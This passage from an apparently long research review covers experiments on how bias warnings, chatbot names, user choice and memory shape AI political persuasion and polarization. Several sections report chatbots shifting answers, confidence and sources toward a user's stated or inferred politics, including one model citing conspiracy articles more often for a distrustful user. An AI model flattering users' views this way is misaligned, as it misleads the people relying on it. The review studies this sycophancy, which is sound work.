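(1 − 0.86 ÷ 1.20) × 100% ≈ 28%

The 95% intervals are 16% to 40% for the heavy warning and 9% to 35% for the light one. They overlap so much that the facts about Altman may have added nothing. The heavy warning also reduced complete changes of mind. In the heavy-warning group, 22.1% of people ended up not agreeing with the misconception at all or switched to the economists' side, compared with 34.4% in the control group.

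The heavy warning could have reduced the conversation's effect by more than 28%. The researchers selected people who agreed with a misconception, and some of them would have given a lower answer the second time without any conversation, through regression to the mean. If this accounts for 0.30 points of the fall in every group, the conversation itself lowered the control group's answers by 0.90 points and the heavy-warning group's by 0.56, a reduction of 38%. The experiment did not include a group that never talked to ChatGPT, which would have shown how much to subtract. Between 20% and 24% of participants also failed to recall afterwards which bias, if any, they had read about, so the average includes people who may have skimmed the warning.

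The neutral notice had no detectable effect on persuasion. It probably did not reduce persuasion by more than about 17%, the upper end of its margin of error.

The warnings' effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The heavy warning's estimated effect was larger among Democrats, which would make sense if more Republicans were already suspicious. In the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and the warnings closed that gap. But the party comparison is weak because, by a rough calculation, its margin of error is about as large as the heavy warning's whole effect. The same goes for the finding that strong partisans, people who especially dislike the other party and people who trust AI less did not respond differently from everyone else.

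To learn how the warnings worked, DiGiuseppe and Robison analysed the transcripts. They expected that people who distrusted ChatGPT might write less, brush its points aside or argue back. Counting words was simple. To measure the other two responses, they had another AI model read pairs of conversations and choose the one in which the human was more argumentative, or more dismissive. Each transcript appeared in about 30 comparisons. A statistical method called a Bradley–Terry model then turned the choices into scores, much as a chess rating system turns wins and losses into ratings. If person A scores *a* and person B scores *b*, then:

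chance that A looks more argumentative than B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

People who had read the heavy warning wrote more and scored higher on argumentativeness, with little sign that they were more dismissive or had lost interest. The discount therefore doesn't seem to come from people ignoring a source they distrust, although people can argue back out of honest doubt as well as party loyalty.

People who read the heavy warning were also less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again (by 0.20 standard deviations) and less supportive of politicians using AI to learn about policy (by 0.24).

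Nobody in the experiment read that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so the results can't show whether people object only to an AI that favours the other party or to any AI with a political lean. A Republican told that ChatGPT leans right might find it more persuasive than the control group did, or might discount it because it is biased at all. The researchers could have tested this by showing Republicans the warning they wrote for Democrats.

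### A warning about persuasion, with no party in it

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that chatbots can sound confident when they are wrong, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. The warning did not mention any political party.

The warning draws on two older ideas about persuasion. *Persuasion knowledge* is what people learn over their lives about how others try to influence them. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, who set out the theory in 1994, argued that people respond differently once they recognize an attempt to persuade them. A shopper might enjoy a stranger's compliment on a coat but question the same compliment from a shop assistant who earns commission. *Forewarning* means telling people, before they hear a message, that someone will try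 to change their mind or which position that person will take. It gives them a reason to listen critically and a chance to prepare objections.

In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers averaged each participant's answers to four questions about housing and zoning with their choice of which charity should receive $100, one that works to prevent gentrification or one that promotes zoning reform and mixed-use housing. In the second experiment, 1,216 people each talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, on topics such as the death penalty, gun background checks and the minimum wage. The AI argued against the person's initial position, or took a random side if they had started near the middle.

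| Warning | Change in movement toward the AI's side, 0–100 scale | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General warning, housing | −1.81 points | −2.89 to −0.74 |
| General warning, 15 topics | −3.23 points | −6.51 to +0.04 |
| General warning plus the AI's assigned side, 15 topics | −3.50 points | −6.93 to −0.06 |

Orchinik and Rand combined all the comparisons and estimated that the warnings cut attitude change by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. They estimated a 46% reduction for the general warning alone.

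The estimated reduction of about a half is less certain than its interval suggests. The pooled reduction was 2.06 points and the pooled movement without a warning was 8.42 points, a reduction of only 24%. The researchers instead calculated a percentage for each topic and each style of argument and then averaged the percentages, which weights the comparisons differently. The 8.42 figure is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. The reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale is the more reliable result.

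One group in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take. For example, they read that someone had instructed it to persuade them that illegal immigration increases crime. The added information made no detectable difference, perhaps because an AI that argues against people for three rounds makes its position obvious anyway, though they could not as easily have guessed that someone had instructed it to do so.

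The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in generative AI, which fell by less than a point out of 100. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protects people from political persuasion without making them suspicious of everything an AI tells them. But they did not test whether it also makes people less receptive to accurate information. The warning was true in these experiments because the researchers had instructed the AI to argue one side, so people were right to be more careful. A user who reads the same warning and then asks a chatbot for a neutral summary might discount the answer even if it is accurate.

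In both this experiment and DiGiuseppe and Robison's, some participants may have guessed from the warning that the researchers expected them to resist, and answered accordingly. The charity choice in the housing experiment makes this a little less likely, because it involved real money as well as an opinion.

### When the fact-checker is Grok

The warnings in these experiments gave people a new reason to distrust a chatbot. Many users already have opinions about particular chatbots, and seeing a chatbot's name is enough for those opinions to influence them. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied how people respond to the fact-checks that Grok and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, post on X when users ask whether a claim is true. The study included a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans.

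The fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Democrats and Republicans differed in their responses to fact-checks they knew Grok had written, but not to those they knew Perplexity had written. Rand also reported on Bluesky that trust in Grok was highly polarized.

The split can't be compared with the 28% attenuation in the ChatGPT experiment, because a gap between parties is not the same thing as an average reduction. Suppose that an unnamed fact-check moves both parties by 10 points, and consider three invented results after the researchers add Grok's name:

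| What Grok's name does | Republicans move | Democrats move | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with Republicans and hurts with Democrats | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Hurts only with Democrats | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Hurts with both, but more with Democrats | 8 | 4 | 4 |

All three possibilities produce the same party gap. In the first, an AI gains influence with people who associate it with their own side. In the last, the name makes Grok less persuasive to everyone. Comparing each party's responses with and without the name shows which one occurred.

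An AI system's name also gives people more information than a party label does. A Democrat might discount Grok because of Elon Musk's politics, because Musk has intervened in its answers, or because she has seen it make mistakes. A Republican might trust it because he uses it every day. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a real reputation, but not how much of that reaction comes from partisanship.

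Perplexity's result suggests that an AI's fact-check divides the parties only if people connect that AI with one of them. An earlier experiment also suggests this. In Hoq, Facciani and Weninger's *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), 1,000 people rated 21 political headlines. Some saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline's credibility, and others saw a rating of its political bias from the news service Ground News. ChatGPT's assessments raised accuracy ratings by similar amounts whether or not the headline suited the reader's politics, but readers discounted the Ground News ratings on headlines from the other side.

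The comparison between an AI and an institution is imperfect. A bias rating indicates which way a story leans, not whether it is true, so readers may be using it sensibly when they give less credence to a story from the other side. Responses to ChatGPT also differed across the political spectrum. Liberals, for instance, reacted most strongly when it labelled a headline inaccurate.

### Fact-checkers that lean left and right

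He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two chatbots with opposite political leans. In their first study, 412 US adults each rated how much they trusted eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. Two true and two false headlines favoured each party. Participants then checked four of the headlines with one chatbot and the other four with the second, and rated each headline again.

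Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.1. The left-leaning one could search only left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to reflect liberal principles, and the right-leaning one had the conservative equivalent. Each had to open with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cite a fact-checking organization such as Snopes if possible. The researchers showed participants examples of the outlets each chatbot used, such as the *Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, and coloured the citations blue or red, but never described the chatbots as liberal or conservative. Most participants recognized which way each chatbot leaned.

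| Headline | Verdict | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| True | "True" (correct) | +0.93 |
| False | "False" (correct) | −0.78 |
| True | "False" (wrong) | −0.96 |
| False | "True" (wrong) | +0.45 |

Both chatbots changed people's trust in the headlines, and it made little difference whether the chatbot's political lean matched the user's. For true headlines, trust rose slightly more when the two matched (Cliff's delta = 0.11, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means neither group tends to score higher). If ties are ignored and one person is picked at random from each group, the person with the matching chatbot would show the larger rise in trust about 55 times out of 100.

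The match mattered more when a true headline was bad for the user's own side. He and colleagues measured two distances on a seven-point political scale, one from the user to the chatbot as the user saw it, and one from the user to the headline. For true headlines, their model gives:

effect of one more step of distance from the chatbot = 0.099 − 0.051 × distance from the headline

When a headline is about two steps away from the user politically, the chatbot's politics make no difference to the gain in trust. When the headline is four steps away, each step between the user and the chatbot lowers the gain by about 0.1 points. A user who sees the chatbot as four steps away would then gain about 0.4 points less than one who thinks it shares their politics. That is a sizeable part of the average gain of 0.93, but it applies only to strongly uncongenial headlines.

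The model fits a straight line, which hides differences between levels of political distance. When the researchers grouped chatbots by whether users saw them as close to their own politics, middling or distant, the middling chatbots did significantly better than the distant ones on uncongenial true headlines, while the close ones did not differ significantly from either. Partisans often see a chatbot at a middling distance as fairly moderate, so moderation may have helped more than agreement.

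Political distance between user and chatbot made no significant difference to how readily users gave up belief in false headlines, even when the headline favored the user's side. For example, a conservative who believed a false story about a Democrat was about as likely to give it up when a left-leaning chatbot called it false as when a chatbot closer to their own politics did.

The evidence about distance has some weaknesses. The researchers randomized the order of the chatbots but could not randomize how participants saw them. Participants rated each chatbot's politics after using it, so some may have called it biased because it had confirmed an unwelcome headline. The pattern also did not recur in the team's second study, in which people could choose their chatbot and mostly picked a congenial one.

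The wrong verdicts are more worrying, though the chatbots correctly labelled 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot and the kind of headline. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. People were somewhat less swayed when a chatbot wrongly called a false headline true, perhaps because they already had some doubts. "Unverifiable" verdicts also lowered trust, by 0.63 points for true headlines and 0.49 for false ones.

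DeVerna and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023). According to He and colleagues, the version of ChatGPT in that experiment labelled only 15% of true headlines as true, and its wrong verdicts affected people's beliefs. It could not search the web, and participants saw screenshots of its answers rather than talking to it.

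AI fact-checkers often confirm claims, so it would matter if people discounted those confirmations because of partisanship. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests from X users asking Grok to verify a post. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called true or false, it called 51.4% true. This doesn't show that the verdicts were right. Wack and Warren cite Renault and colleagues' comparison of 188 posts, in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so many of these claims were hard for anyone to judge.

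### Why the size of the discount varies

| Experiment | What people learned | What the AI did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT leans toward the other party | Argued against an economic belief | 23–28% less movement |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI can be biased, in no stated direction | Argued against an economic belief | Nothing detectable |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can be prompted to persuade | Argued against a political opinion | 46–48% less movement |
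| Renault and colleagues | Grok wrote the fact-check | Judged whether a claim was true | Responses split by party |
| Renault and colleagues | Perplexity wrote the fact-check | Judged whether a claim was true | No split |
| He and colleagues | Which news outlets the chatbot used | Judged headlines on request | A small discount on uncongenial true headlines |

The clearest conflict is between the two messages that mentioned no party. The neutral notice, which said that AI can be imperfect but reassured people that its makers were working on the problem, had no effect. Orchinik and Rand's message, which told people that someone could have instructed the AI to manipulate them, cut persuasion substantially. DiGiuseppe and Robison's party warnings did not mention any intention to persuade, but they did give people a specific reason to expect a one-sided answer. A vague reminder that AI makes mistakes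 seems less effective than a reason to think that this particular answer leaves something out. This fits the earlier experiment, in which a general warning about unreliable AI did not protect readers from a misleading article.

The kind of claim probably also matters. On a question such as whether to raise the minimum wage, a persuader can mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention, so people have good reason to discount its claims when they learn it is one-sided. The economic misconceptions had an answer that most economists accept, although people still had to trust ChatGPT's account of it. The headlines were more specific, and users could see citations to news outlets and fact-checkers. The discount was largest for political opinions, smaller for economic beliefs and smallest for headlines. Orchinik and Rand caution that their warning might work differently on factual beliefs.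 But the experiments also differ in their warnings, models and participants, so this order could be a coincidence.

The conversations also had different purposes. In the first two experiments, the AI tried to persuade people who disagreed with it. In the headline study, people used a tool to check whether something was true, and they may not have seen its verdict as an attempt to persuade them. That study also measured trust in unfamiliar news stories, which is probably easier to shift than an opinion about rent control that someone has held for years.

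For the Republican who asks about tax revenue, DiGiuseppe and Robison's result is the closest match, because "tax cuts pay for themselves" was one of their six topics. A 28% attenuation would reduce his movement from 10 points to about 7. The attenuation could be larger if he has distrusted ChatGPT for years, since a belief he formed himself may influence him more than a paragraph he read a minute earlier, or smaller if he is only looking up a figure.

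### Whether anyone moved away from the AI

None of the four papers reports backfire on average. In the ChatGPT experiment, agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points even after the heavy warning. Everyone talked to ChatGPT, so the experiment can't strictly rule out backfire. But agreement is unlikely to have fallen further without the conversation, since people answered the same question twice in one survey.

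Counterarguing is supposed to cause worldview backfire. In the transcripts, people who had read the heavy warning did argue back more, but they still ended up closer to the economists' view. Arguing seems to have reduced the shift in their views without reversing it.

People in the headline study also moved toward the verdicts on average, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Political distance from the chatbot made some of the gains in trust smaller but did not turn them into losses. Grok's case is less clear, because beliefs could improve overall even if one group moved the other way. A party split is not evidence that this happened, since it could also appear if Democrats accepted Grok's fact-checks, but less readily than Republicans did.

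### Partisanship or suspicion of a hidden motive

The results support two explanations for why people discount an AI's political claims. They may resist the AI because it belongs to the other side, or they may resist any source they suspect of trying to steer them, in which case a party label matters because it suggests that motive.

Two findings suggest that people become generally suspicious of the AI rather than only correcting for its political lean. Orchinik and Rand obtained a discount at least as large as DiGiuseppe and Robison's without mentioning a party. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that their warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception suited the participant's party. Suppose a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, and it then tells him that rent control reduces the supply of affordable housing. If he were only correcting for its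 lean, he should find this answer especially convincing, because he wouldn't expect it from a left-leaning source. The warnings still reduced persuasion in such cases, which suggests general suspicion, although many participants may not have known which party tends to favour rent control.

The main evidence for partisanship is that Grok's name divided the two parties. If a political reputation only made people suspicious, the name should have affected both parties in the same way. In the ChatGPT experiment, stronger dislike of the other party did not predict a larger discount, but that test provides only weak evidence.

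Researchers could separate the two accounts by varying the party label and the warning about persuasion independently, so that some people saw neither, some saw one and some saw both. Suppose the conversation moves a Republican by 10 points without either notice, the label alone reduces this shift by 30%, and the warning alone halves it. The table shows what each account predicts.

| What he reads before the conversation | If the label only raises suspicion | If party has an effect of its own |
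|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| ChatGPT leans Democratic | 7 | 7 |
| ChatGPT leans Republican | 7 | 10 or more |
| The AI has instructions to persuade you | 5 | 5 |
| Instructions to persuade, and leans Democratic | 5 | 3.5 |
| Instructions to persuade, and leans Republican | 5 | 5 or more |

The third and fifth rows are the most useful for telling whether party matters separately from suspicion. If only suspicion matters, people should also discount an AI that leans toward their own party, and the label should have no further effect once they know the AI is trying to persuade them. If party matters separately, a label matching their own party should not reduce persuasion, and a label for the opposing party should reduce it even after the warning. Adding a seventh group that never talked to the AI would allow a test for backfire, in which people move away from the position the AI argues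 for.

If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, such an experiment would need about 1,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 7 and 10 points. Detecting the difference between 3.5 and 5 would take about 4,400 per group, or more than 30,000 across all seven groups. Asking participants for their opinions before the conversation could roughly halve these numbers. Hackenburg and colleagues collected more than twice as many responses in their study of 707 issues, so the design is expensive but feasible.

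Researchers could also run the experiment with real names instead of written warnings, showing some people an answer labeled "Grok" and others the same answer labeled "ChatGPT". Warnings are easier to control, but names would come closer to how people judge chatbots outside an experiment.

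## Choosing a congenial chatbot, and chatbots that adapt to the user

In the warning experiments, the researchers decided which chatbot people used. Outside an experiment, a Republican who thinks ChatGPT is liberal can ask Grok instead. Psychologists call this *selective exposure*, the habit of seeking out sources one expects to agree with. If he stays with ChatGPT, he may still find its answers more agreeable than he expected, because chatbots tend to adjust their answers to fit the information they have about the user. Either way, he may seldom see an answer he wants to discount.

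### Who picks which chatbot

For their study of fact-checks on X, Renault and colleagues collected all 1,671,841 English-language requests from users who tagged Grok or Perplexity from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. According to the news site Indicator, the most common message users sent Grok in its first six months on the platform was some version of "is this true?"

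The Republican lean among Grok's users could partly reflect who posts about politics on X. That can't easily explain why Perplexity's users on the same platform lean Democratic. Democrats who tagged Perplexity instead of Grok, which X's owner Elon Musk promotes, may have done so because of his politics, but the data don't show why people chose either chatbot.

Choosing Grok did little to protect Republicans from unwelcome verdicts. Both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones, and supporters of both parties were more likely to ask about Republicans' posts. When the two chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one rated it true and the other false.

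In their second study, He and colleagues asked 293 US adults to rate eight political headlines, choose one of the two chatbots described in the previous section, and check all eight headlines with it. The menu gave examples of the news outlets each chatbot searched. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. More than a third of conservatives therefore chose the chatbot that leaned the other way, compared with about one in nine liberals.

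Moderates may have preferred the left-leaning chatbot because the *Guardian* and MSNBC seemed more conventional to them than Breitbart and Newsmax. Participants couldn't choose a neutral chatbot, so the study can't show how many people would choose a partisan one if a balanced one were available.

Participants who chose their chatbot still changed their minds. After a correct verdict, trust in true headlines rose by 1.09 points on the five-point scale, and trust in false ones fell by 0.85. Both shifts were slightly larger than in the first study, in which participants had to use both chatbots, though the two studies recruited different people. Across the two studies, the right-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 80–86% of true headlines, compared with 88–91% for the left-leaning one, so conservatives who chose the right-leaning chatbot probably received slightly fewer correct verdicts.

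Both chatbots had to cite fact-checking organizations, which probably kept their verdicts fairly similar. A developer could omit that rule and build a chatbot that is more protective of its users' beliefs. But a chatbot's marketing doesn't reliably predict its answers, as a test of Gab's Arya reported by The Decoder showed.

### Most people use the same few chatbots

Few Americans use a chatbot with a strong partisan reputation. The table shows results from two surveys from early 2026. The first column comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), and the second from a poll of 2,021 adults that Ipsos (2026) ran with the research group Epoch AI.

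| Chatbot | Ever use (February) | Used in the past week (March) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 31% |
| Gemini | 24% | 21% |
| Copilot | 17% | 11% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 8% |
| Grok | 8% | 5% |
| Claude | 6% | 3% |
| Perplexity | Not listed | 2% |

About 45% of adults in Pew's sample were Republicans or leaned Republican. Even if every Grok user were in that group, they would make up only about 18% of it, and some of them presumably also use ChatGPT.

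Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots. They also seem to use the same ones. In *From I've Heard of That to I Use It* (2025), a survey by the market-research firm EMI Research Solutions, 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had used ChatGPT in the past 30 days, and the ranking of chatbots was the same in each party. If many Republicans avoided ChatGPT for political reasons, their rate should be lower than Democrats'. The evidence is rough, because EMI combined several online panels whose rates of ChatGPT use ranged from 36% to 71%.

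People probably choose a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with politics. In Pew's survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work. A Republican who drafts emails with ChatGPT all day can also ask it about tax cuts. Like the voters in Pew's October survey, Americans who asked Claude about politics mostly wanted information rather than recommendations, and they asked for more information near elections, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*.

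Selective exposure may matter more among people who follow politics closely, such as those who request fact-checks on X. For most users, the more important question is whether general-purpose chatbots change their answers to suit the person asking.

### How answers come to fit the user

Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that chatbots' tendency to agree with users comes largely from training. Developers have people rank several answers to the same prompt, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly ranked ones. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the training rewards agreement along with usefulness.

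A single line about the user can be enough to shift a chatbot's political answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel gave six models 500 multiple-choice questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the asker gave no identity, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions, depending on the model. That figure rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat and fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican.

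The Republican label moved the answers about eight times as far as the Democratic one on the study's main measure. This fits Törnberg and Schimmel's argument that models treat an anonymous questioner as a Democrat. When asked what the person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic option 75% of the time with no label, 87% with the Democratic label and 19% with the Republican one. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, Democrats get roughly the same answers whether or not they mention their party, but Republicans get very different answers when they mention theirs.

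Because few people open a conversation by declaring their ideology, Timoneda wrote scripts in which users revealed their views gradually over seven messages, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The experiment included 7,500 conversations across six systems and five topics, and two AI judges scored the answers. On abortion, the scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and the five kinds of user ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

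| System | Abortion answers that took no position | Shift toward the user's view per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 |
| Mistral Small | 78% | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | – |

The first column includes answers that set out both sides without choosing one. The second includes only answers that took a position, which came from a minority of conversations for every model except GPT-5.5.

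GPT-5.5 adapted to almost everyone, but unevenly. Its answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones, so it agreed with the liberals but offered the conservatives a compromise. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Grok took few positions, and those averaged 4.05 for strong liberals and 0.07 for strong conservatives.

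Choice and adaptation could also combine. If a strong liberal and a strong conservative both ask GPT-5.5, the positions they receive are about 3.6 points apart. If the conservative switches to Grok and it takes a position, the gap grows to about 8.3 points. But Grok usually took no position. If answers without a position are counted as the midpoint of the scale, Grok's average stays near 5 for every kind of user. That is about the same as the position GPT-5.5 gave the conservative, so switching would barely change the gap.

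Adaptation also depends on the topic. All six systems shifted toward the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so developers seem to have restrained the tendency to adapt on politics, not removed it. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave every kind of user the same firm answers. Grok shifted the most toward climate sceptics. Answers about tax revenue might also be fairly consistent across users, since most economists agree on it, although the parties dispute it more openly than Nazism.

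Other results suggest that a user's politics can affect how chatbots present facts. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model play five characters, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive, and argue with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. According to the abstract, the two chatbots moved toward the character's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, expressed different levels of confidence in identical factual claims, and recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives.

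Bisbee and colleagues' design made agreement likely, because it told the characters to keep trying to win the chatbot over until they succeeded or thought they never would. Timoneda's users pressed for an answer but didn't argue with it. Chatbots may therefore hold to a fact when a user merely disagrees and soften it when the user keeps pushing. The chatbot in Bisbee's experiment shifted most with extreme and confrontational characters, who are probably rarer among real users.

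### Real users and scripted ones

Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and had them install a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts. The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on, so that the model could draw on earlier chats, and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without being told which answers used memory.

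The researchers asked ChatGPT each question twice because its answers to the same question vary. After subtracting this ordinary variation, they found that memory changed answers by about 0.1 points on average. Memory also moved answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, mostly by changing what they emphasized. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone, and they describe the results as preliminary.

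Some individual answers changed more than the average. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, asked whom to support for the Senate. The answer scored 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, when it recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who asked about prescription drug costs got an answer that scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so adaptation made the answer more neutral, not Republican.

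Bisbee and colleagues also looked for adaptation among real users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Almost no users stated an ideology, so the researchers scored their wording. Using 60 pairs of terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", they gave each user and each set of replies a score from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms). Across 7,674 political conversations, a one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in the chatbot's. The association was stronger, at 0.42, when comparing conversations by the same person, which suggests that the replies depended more on the wording of the conversation than on any fixed idea of the user.

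A chatbot can repeat a user's term without agreeing with him, and the repetition can make its reply easier to follow. The conversations also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Bisbee and colleagues think the effect is almost certainly smaller than the one their scripted characters produced.

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested memory under tighter control by giving six recent models a fixed set of search results about the midterms and one remembered sentence about the user. The sentence "The user identifies as a Republican" shifted the first three cited sources rightward, equivalent to replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. The matching sentence about Democrats had no significant effect, perhaps because the models' citations already leaned left. Naming the user's favourite publisher had a much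 larger effect, raising that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points.

When its memory included a sentence saying that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing a falsehood or conspiracy theory in 54% of its answers, up from 24% with no memory. OpenAI's three models never cited one. Citing an article doesn't mean endorsing it, but it does give the user a link to it.

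| Who asked | What the system knew | Size of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 160 ChatGPT users, in their own accounts | Memory of earlier chats | 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party |
| Real users in WildChat | The wording of their messages | 0.32 points in wording for each point in the user's |
| Scripted user | One remembered sentence (Republican) | One source swapped in about one answer in five |
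| Scripted user | Seven messages about abortion | 3.6 points out of 10 between strong liberals and strong conservatives (GPT-5.5) |
| Scripted user | A one-line label (conservative Republican) | 28 to 62 percentage points fewer answers closer to Democrats' |
| Scripted arguer | A long argument | Moved toward the user's view in 60–90% of conversations |

The rows use different units, but the first and fourth can be roughly compared. If Democrats and Republicans each got the average shift in the Princeton audit, memory would put the answers they receive about 0.17 points apart on a scale 6 points wide, or 3% of the scale. The gap in GPT-5.5's answers on abortion was 36% of its scale, more than ten times as large.

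Much of that difference probably comes from what the researchers asked. The Princeton questions covered Senate candidates, tariffs and local election news, while Timoneda's users demanded a personal opinion on abortion. The scripted users at the two ends also had strong views and had just spent several messages explaining them, whereas a chatbot's memory of an ordinary user may contain very little about politics. The studies also used different systems, and ChatGPT adds instructions that the developer interface leaves out.

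The Princeton figure could also be too low. With memory off, the model often still has access to the user's full name and rough location, so any adaptation to those would appear in both sets of answers and the comparison would miss it. The audit also measured only the effect of earlier chats, while the scripted studies found the largest shifts during an ongoing argument. On present evidence, a Republican's past chats would slightly change ChatGPT's answer to a single question about tax cuts, but if he argued with it for ten minutes, what he said during the argument would matter more.

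### Whether users want agreement

Many people seem to value balance. In the earlier tests of unlabelled answers, Free Systems found that readers rated balanced answers higher than ones that favoured their own side, while Stray and colleagues found that they rated them almost as high. Verasight found that most partisans, 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats, were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate.

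The training process suggests the opposite, because following raters' preferences made models agreeable. Both can be true, since people may mark down an obviously one-sided answer and still like one that starts from their own concerns, uses their words and raises the objections they would have raised. The slant in the Princeton audit was of this second kind, which is hard for users to spot because they see only their own answers. Timoneda points out that differences in how a system treats people show up only when someone compares conversations.

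La Banca (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Campinas in Brazil also found that models mirror a user's stated politics. One of the researchers recommends asking for more balanced responses. Such instructions worked in the American tests, but people who ask for balance are already worried about bias, and the users whose chatbots adapt to them most may see no reason to ask.

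## Polarizing or moderating

A chatbot that adapts to each user could entrench users' existing opinions, while one that gives everybody roughly the same answer could bring the parties closer together. Researchers have reported both outcomes, partly because they measured different gaps between the parties.

### Opinions, facts and feelings

*Attitude polarization* is a growing distance between the parties' opinions, for example on whether to raise taxes. Some researchers instead measure extremity, which is how far each person stands from the middle of the scale. The two measures can conflict. Suppose an unusual Republican rates his support for a tax rise at 90 out of 100, and a chatbot persuades him to lower it to 60. He has become less extreme, but he has moved toward his own party, so the gap between the parties has grown.

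*Gaps in factual belief* are differences over questions with a right answer, such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. These gaps can grow while both parties become better informed. *Affective polarization* is growing dislike between the parties' supporters. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how warmly they feel toward each party, from 0 to 100, and subtracting one rating from the other.

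Talking with a chatbot can change how partisans feel about the parties without changing their opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 US Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that spoke as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. For the comparison group, the chatbot spoke as a member of their own party and agreed with them. People whose chatbot spoke for the other party but agreed with them ended up 5.3 points less polarized in their feelings (11% of the starting average), mainly because they warmed to the other party. Those whose chatbot spoke for their own party but disagreed with them ended up 3.1 points less polarized (7%), mostly because they cooled toward their own party.

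None of these conversations detectably changed people's own positions on the issue. The differences in feelings were gone when people were surveyed again at least four weeks later. The experiment had no group that talked to nobody, so it can't show whether an agreeable fellow partisan makes people dislike the other party more than they otherwise would.

### A simple model

The effect on opinions is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose Republicans average 30 and Democrats 70 on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with an AI closes 20% of the distance between each person and the AI's position:

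new average = old average + 0.2 × (AI's position − old average)

| What people use | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| The same AI, at 50 | 34 | 66 | 32 |
| The same AI, at 90 | 42 | 74 | 32 |
| The same AI, at 50, discounted 28% by Republicans | 32.9 | 66 | 33.1 |
| The same AI, at 90, discounted 28% by Republicans | 38.6 | 74 | 35.4 |
| Separate AIs, at 40 and 60 | 32 | 68 | 36 |
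| Separate AIs, at 20 and 80 | 28 | 72 | 44 |

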